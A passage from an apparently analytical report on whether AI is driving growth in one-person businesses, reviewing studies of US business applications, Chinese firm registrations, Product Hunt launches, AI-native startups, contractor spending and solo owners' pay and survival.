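Construction and wholesale trade are the weakest part of the design. High interest rates hurt builders and tariffs hurt wholesalers, but neither affects a consultant much. If these problems held applications down by ten points between 2024 and 2026, the real gap between the groups would be about 17 points instead of 27. The parallel movement since 2015 makes the comparison fair for ordinary years, but it doesn't establish whether 2025 was an ordinary year for builders. Repeating the exercise with several other low-AI sectors would be an easy test.

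Palagashvili calls her results descriptive and doesn't claim that AI caused them. Because there are other possible explanations, AI probably contributed to the growth in professional services, but its share is unknown. The occupation figures are the best evidence that it contributed, since there is no obvious reason a tax rule for Etsy sellers would lead management analysts, accountants and economists to work alone but not roofers. Remote work remains a serious alternative because it could also explain that difference, as roofers can't work from home.

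Plumbers and heating engineers belong to the comparison group, and nothing in the data suggests that AI has multiplied one-person firms in their trades. The flat line for applications is weaker evidence about them than it seems, because the Census model flags many specialty trade applicants as likely employers and removes them from the series. The household survey doesn't have that problem, and it shows solo self-employment in construction and wholesale falling slightly. A small accounting office is in the other group, because it belongs to professional services and accountants are among the ten most exposed occupations. Its owner is therefore more likely than a heating firm's owner to face new one-person competitors. Dental practices are in neither group.

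### New firms in China

A study of China comes closer to a causal test. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the registration records of more than 12 million firms founded between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 cells of about five square kilometres and called a cell high in AI skills if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. Then they compared high and low cells within the same city, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This removes the effect of anything that affected a whole city equally in a given quarter, such as a local subsidy.

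After the release, the high cells gained about five more new firms a quarter than the low cells. This adds up to around 51,000 extra firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in the country. The whole increase came from small firms, which Cai and colleagues define as those with less than one million yuan of registered capital, while fewer large firms started. Founding teams shrank, a larger share of founders were starting their first firm, and repeat founders set up smaller firms than before.

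Places with AI patents may be busy, well-connected places that would have done well anyway. Cai and colleagues tested this and found that the effect largely disappeared when they replaced AI patents with other patents. It shrank by 80% to 85% when they looked instead at places that had produced many new firms before 2019. They also assigned the high label to cells at random a hundred times and found no effect.

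The end of China's strict Covid controls, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, is harder to rule out as a cause. The comparison removes city-wide effects of the reopening, but office and technology districts may have recovered faster than the neighbourhoods around them. The test with other patents helps, because districts with many engineers in other fields should have recovered faster too. A boom in AI investment could also have led people near AI companies to set up firms that sell to the AI industry, which has little to do with office work. This explanation is less likely to be the main one, because Cai and colleagues found the largest increases among businesses that apply AI, such as shops, business services and online platforms.

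The study's larger limitation for a question about owners without staff is that it measures firm size by registered capital and number of shareholders. These show that the new firms started small, but a firm with one shareholder and little capital may employ ten people. The study is good evidence that AI helps people start small firms, but provides little evidence about whether they run them alone. Construction was again an exception, with slightly fewer new firms in the high-AI cells.

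### Whether existing firms are losing their staff

All of these figures describe people starting businesses. If the heating firm's owner let the office worker go, it would not show up in business applications, and the firm would still count as an employer because it has technicians.

Before AI, few people who worked alone went on to hire staff. Davis et al. linked the tax records of employers and nonemployers in selected industries and found that 3% of about seven million nonemployers, or some 220,000 firms, took on a paid employee within three years. The Minneapolis Fed cites a study in which between 3% and 14% hired anyone within seven years, most of them in the first year. Owners in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey were far more optimistic about hiring.

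These rates tightly limit how many jobs new one-person firms could be replacing. If 100 more people than usual start one-person firms, only three to 14 of them would have hired somebody in the past. The 90,000 extra applications a month therefore can't represent 90,000 office jobs that owners decided not to create, even if every applicant uses AI.

A search found no published figures on firms moving from employer to nonemployer status. Goetz and colleagues have built a database that should eventually make such figures possible. It follows nonemployers from year to year and records changes of legal form, which are uncommon, but its link to employer records is still under construction. Some sole proprietors in the data have a tax number only because they once had staff, so the database already includes former employers, though nobody has counted them.

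Even a finished link would have trouble with the firms that matter most here:

- An incorporated accountant on a salary still counts as an employer firm after the only clerk leaves.
- A firm that switches to leased workers can look as if it had lost its staff.
- A business that changes its tax number or its name when its staffing changes can look like one firm closing and another opening.

The number of small employers offers a crude check. Morris County EDC's article puts US firms with between one and 499 employees at 5.58 million in 2023, up from 5.53 million in 2022, so small employers were not disappearing overall by then. Choices reports that in rural areas the number of employer businesses fell and the number of nonemployers rose between 2000 and 2021, before language models were widely used. Owners may have let their staff go, or shopkeepers may have retired while other people took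 up driving and freelance work.

A real shift would also be hard to see in totals like these for years. About 57% of US firms, roughly 3.2 million of 5.58 million, have fewer than five employees. If AI led 1% of them to lose their last employee each year, 32,000 firms would become nonemployer businesses. That is about a twentieth of the normal annual increase in such businesses, which was 616,000 in 2023, and well within the variation that ride-hailing alone can produce.

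Payroll tax returns could settle whether AI is increasing the number of one-person firms. Employers file them every quarter, so if a firm stops filing but its owner still reports business income, the firm has lost its staff and survived. Researchers could compare how often this happened before and after 2024, and compare accounting and consulting with the building trades. They could count companies whose only remaining employee is the owner as a separate group. The same returns could show whether firms of five are becoming firms of four, a change that an office worker in a heating company has more reason to worry about.

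## How one-person firms perform against firms with partners or staff

More people starting businesses alone doesn't mean those businesses do as well as firms with partners or staff. The best data for that comparison come from software startups, because their launches and funding leave public records. For local service firms, there are only partial figures on contractors, owners' pay and closures.

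### Products launched by one person and by teams

People launch new apps and online tools on the website Product Hunt, where users vote on them and the site ranks each day's launches. Every launch names its makers. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) used 160,143 launches to compare products with one maker and products with two or more. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who ran the startup training experiment.) Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and people working alone accounted for most of the growth.

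Kim and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences to measure how the gap between the two groups changed from its 2022 level. The Chinese study of new firms used the same method to compare neighbourhoods. The next table converts their estimates from logarithms.

| Year | Solo launches per team launch, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | +6% (could be chance) |
| 2020 | +5% (could be chance) |
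| 2021 | −10% |
| 2023 | +10% |
| 2024 | +23% |
| 2025 | +86% |

The claim that solo launches grew nearly 90% more than team launches comes from the 2025 figure. The average for the whole period after ChatGPT's release is about 30%.

The method's main weakness is that teams had access to ChatGPT too, so there was no group without it for comparison. The estimates show how much faster solo launches grew than team launches, but not how many solo launches AI caused. They also count twice any founder who drops a partner, as one more solo launch and one fewer team launch. Suppose there are 100 solo and 100 team launches, and AI lets the makers of ten team products launch alone instead. The split becomes 110 to 90, so the ratio of solo to team launches rises by 22%, although solo launches rise by only 10% and the total doesn't change.

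The timing also doesn't fit ChatGPT's release well. The ratio rose by about a tenth between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, a rise that Kim and colleagues trace to three unusual months in 2021. By far the largest jump came in 2025, more than two years after the release, which better fits the spread of tools that write whole programs.

The share of solo launches grew most in categories where teams had been common, such as financial technology. A category whose solo share started ten points lower gained about three points more. This is consistent with AI doing some of a co-founder's work, but a category that is already 95% solo also has little room to rise.

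#### Follow-up launches and top rankings

Many of the new products may have been quick experiments. The share of solo products with no follow-up launch within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%, or about 215 more such products a year. The rise among team products was less than half as large. This is weak evidence that founders abandoned their products, because the data miss any update that the maker doesn't post on Product Hunt.

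Teams did better at the top of the rankings, where their share of the daily top ten rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. The gains went to teams of four or more, while the share of two-person teams stayed at about 20%. The number of solo products in the top ten fell slightly between two 32-month periods, from 3,171 to 3,036, even though far more solo products launched in the later period, so a solo maker's chance of reaching the top ten fell. At Procter & Gamble, too, pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a top proposal.

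Product Hunt's rankings depend on votes and comments, so they partly measure how many people a maker can persuade to visit the page. A team of five can ask five sets of friends, and large teams may also have had more money for advertising, which the site doesn't record.

The figures for all launches are less clear. Kim and colleagues write that the team share fell by two percentage points, but one of their tables shows a fall from 34.2% to 19.1%. The 34.2% is based on 22,405 launches, while their monthly averages imply about 53,000 launches in the same period and a team share of about 21%. The two-point fall is therefore probably more accurate.

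### Typical and top solo startups

The split is wider in revenue than in the rankings. Carey reports on single-founder startups incorporated through Stripe Atlas, the payment company's service for setting up companies. Their median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than a year earlier, while revenue at the top tenth was 19% higher. The top tenth made about 61 times as much as the median founder, up from 34 times four years earlier. The one-year changes imply that the ratio was about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase happened in 2025.

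The median can fall even if no founder earns less. If five founders make $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000, the median is $3,000. If two more people start companies and make $500 each, it falls to $2,000. Cheap AI tools could have this effect by leading more people to start companies. But newcomers with little revenue would also lower the top tenth's revenue, so the rise there probably reflects real gains for the best companies.

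Solo-founded startups brought in more revenue at first, but after two years the top tenth of startups with co-founders made 53% more than the top tenth of solo ones. If two founders split that revenue equally, each one's share would still be 23% less than a solo founder's. Among startups without outside investors, the 99th percentiles of the two groups differed by only 5%.

These companies aren't necessarily one-person firms. "Solo" here means only that there was no co-founder, so a solo founder with ten employees would count. Carey's article also serves as advertising for Stripe Atlas, although a 23% fall in the median is unlikely to attract customers.

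Carey also compared the top tenth of solo founders with the middle tenth, using companies set up in 2022 and 2023 that had at least two years of revenue data. The top founders sold to customers in ten countries in their first month, compared with three for the middle group. After two years, international sales made up 51% of the top group's revenue and 2% of the middle group's. The comparison leaves out companies that closed early, so it doesn't show whether other founders tried to sell abroad and failed.

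### Work that takes hands and hours

The gap between typical and top solo firms should be far smaller in heating repair than in software, where serving one more customer costs almost nothing. A heating engineer can't sell boiler repairs in forty countries. In the invented figures used earlier, an engineer working alone does 40 repairs a month, and he would have to do 2,440 to earn 61 times as much at the same price. A very good engineer might do 50 and charge a little more for each.

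AI can still raise the engineer's income by saving him time. If it saves him five hours of office work a week, he gains nearly 22 hours a month, enough for five more repairs at four hours each, including travel. Those repairs are worth $750 after costs. If he used to do the paperwork in the evenings, when customers don't want visits, he gains free time but no extra repairs. Hiring a second engineer adds 40 repairs a month, about eight times as many.

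The advantage of teams on Product Hunt doesn't directly apply to the heating firm either. The makers of an app combine different skills in one product, as the pairs at Procter & Gamble did, whereas the firm's three technicians mostly do the same work in different houses.

A solo accountant's room to expand falls somewhere between the software founder's and the engineer's. Clients can be in another city, and software can prepare a simple tax return in minutes, but the accountant still has to review each return, and most are due at about the same time. A dentist has no such room, because treating one more patient takes another appointment.

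### Startups built around AI

Firms can also shrink without becoming one-person businesses. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry, using data on companies that joined the US startup programme Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024 and on a wider group of American startups with venture funding. The AI startups had 25% fewer employees. Engineers made up a larger share of their staff, and the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Investors valued them about as highly as the larger companies, although valuations reflect investors' hopes rather than earnings.

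HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the average AI startup in the Y Combinator group had about 13 employees, while the average non-AI startup had 42. Most of that gap comes from age and industry, because it shrinks to 25% when Kim and Koning compare startups of similar age in the same industry. In the wider group, the gap is only 12%.

How firms were classified may explain part of the difference between 25% and 12%. According to *The Rise of the AI-Native Firm*, a summary of the paper, 990 of the 2,891 Y Combinator startups described themselves as AI companies. For the wider group, Kim and Koning trained software to guess from company descriptions which firms were AI companies. Wrong guesses put some AI firms in the comparison group and some ordinary firms in the AI group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

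For a small service firm, the reason the startups were smaller matters more than the percentage. Kim and Koning distinguish using AI to do existing work faster from building it into what the firm sells. HCAMag reports that companies with AI in the product had about ten fewer employees than similar companies. Staff use of AI tools didn't predict a smaller firm once Kim and Koning accounted for other factors.

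The heating firm's voice agent and bookkeeping tool are internal tools, so these results give its owner little reason to expect a smaller staff. The supplier of those tools is the kind of company that can stay small. FazeShift, for example, handles invoicing and collections for other companies with a team of ten. But the measure of staff use is crude, because Kim and Koning infer it from job advertisements that name tools such as Cursor, a program for writing code, and a firm that uses AI to avoid hiring may not advertise any jobs.

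The gap in employee numbers was largest among startups that deliver services, such as tutoring or customer support. Those built around AI had about 30% as many employees as comparable startups. Dana Snyder's consultancy took a similar approach, which an accounting office could also take but a plumber or a dentist could not.

#### Startups that already had staff

Kim and Koning studied how startups were organised, while *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined whether existing startups cut jobs. Gupta, Qian and colleagues followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of 11 employees, and scored each one by how exposed its employees' tasks were to AI just before ChatGPT's release. Within two quarters of the release, employment at the more exposed startups fell, mainly among junior staff, and it stayed lower.

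The main estimate is an 8% fall in employment for a startup whose tasks were all exposed to AI. The average startup had an exposure score of 31%, which implies a fall of about 2.5%, or roughly a quarter of one job in a firm of 11. The cuts were largest where the founder could write code or had studied computer science. Few dentists or heating engineers have that background, although today's AI tools need much less technical skill than those of 2023.

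Departures caused most of the fall. In large companies, Gupta and colleagues say, the main effect has been less hiring. More startups also formed in the markets most exposed to AI, and the jobs they created roughly offset the losses. Total employment can therefore stay the same while individual firms get smaller and some office workers lose their positions.

### Other people's work in a firm without employees

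A firm with no employees can still depend on other people. Bowen (2026), an economist at the payroll company Gusto, found in *Not So Solo* that 43.5% of solo owners paid at least one contractor in 2025, close to the 38% in the Fed Small Business survey. Of the owners who paid contractors, 61% paid two or more and 13% paid at least ten. The typical working relationship lasted five months, and about a third lasted at least a year.

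Some contractors do office work that AI tools are sold to do. About 14% worked in business and financial jobs such as bookkeeping, and 8% in office and administrative support. Another 27.2% did creative work, including marketing. In professional services, the business and financial share was 27%. In health care, 46% of contractors were clinicians, so a dental practice with no employees on paper could have another dentist treating patients.

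Owners who use contractors typically spend about 10% of revenue on them, and about a quarter spend more than 25%. A solo owner with $300,000 in revenue would pay contractors $30,000 at the typical rate, almost as much as the $31,200 a year that the heating firm pays its office worker. Official statistics would count the solo owner's firm the same way whether the owner had replaced an employee with freelancers, AI or both.

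Bowen estimates that solo owners across the US pay contractors $72 billion a year. That is about $5,500 for each of the 43.5% who use contractors, or roughly four hours of work a week at $25 an hour. The estimate relies heavily on customers of Gusto, a payroll company, who are probably more likely than other solo owners to have somebody to pay. Bowen also applies the 43.5% rate to all 30 million US nonemployer businesses, including people who sell a few hundred dollars' worth of crafts a month.

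The data cover only one year, so they can't show whether AI is reducing the use of contractors. If AI tools were taking over the office work of solo firms, payments to bookkeepers and virtual assistants should fall while payments to electricians and dentists stay about the same. Gusto could check this by comparing payments to each type of contractor from year to year.

### Owners' pay and how long solo firms last

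The most detailed figures on solo owners' pay come from Gusto's *Solopreneurs Thrive with Strong Salaries and Staying Power*. Owners paid themselves an average of about $41,000 in their first year, $76,000 in the second and more than $87,000 by the fifth. They earned about a third less than employees with similar skills at first, but about 25% more by year five. First-year pay varied by trade, from $21,600 for shopkeepers to more than $61,000 for management consultants.

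These averages include only businesses that survived at least five years, paid the owner in at least three-quarters of the months and never had more than one person on the payroll. Suppose 100 people start alone, and 60 of them close within a year after paying themselves $10,000 each. If the other 40 pay themselves $41,000 each, the average for all 100 is $22,400, but a study of survivors reports $41,000. The payroll rule lowers the average, because it excludes owners whose businesses did so well that they hired someone.

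Owners' pay also isn't the same as their income. They raised their own pay by only $2 for every extra $100 of revenue, but some will have taken profits outside the payroll. The figures don't account for the hours owners worked, and most of the businesses must have started before ChatGPT existed, so the figures can't show whether AI tools make solo owners better off.

Firms with partners seem to last longer than one-person firms. Goetz and colleagues found that 36.4% of sole proprietors operating in 2018 had closed or become inactive a year later, compared with 12.5% of partnerships without employees. Sole proprietors with a tax number still closed or became inactive about twice as often as partnerships. If those rates stayed constant, about 22% of sole proprietors with a tax number and 51% of partnerships would still be operating after five years. Actual survival is probably higher for both,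 since the businesses most likely to close tend to do so early.

Having a partner may not explain the difference. Many partnerships exist mainly to own rental property, which needs little daily work and rarely closes, while sole proprietors include people who drive for a ride-hailing app for one summer. Many owners also have a wage job, and Goetz and colleagues found that their businesses were more likely to close. A closure isn't a failure if the owner stopped freelancing because a wage job pays better.

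Solo owners also have less to fall back on when business is bad. Fed Small Business found that 64% of nonemployer firms used the owner's personal funds to deal with financial difficulties, compared with 54% of firms with staff. If a heating engineer who works alone breaks a wrist, a voice agent can still answer calls and book repairs, but nobody can do them. The owner of the five-person firm could take six weeks off while three technicians kept working.
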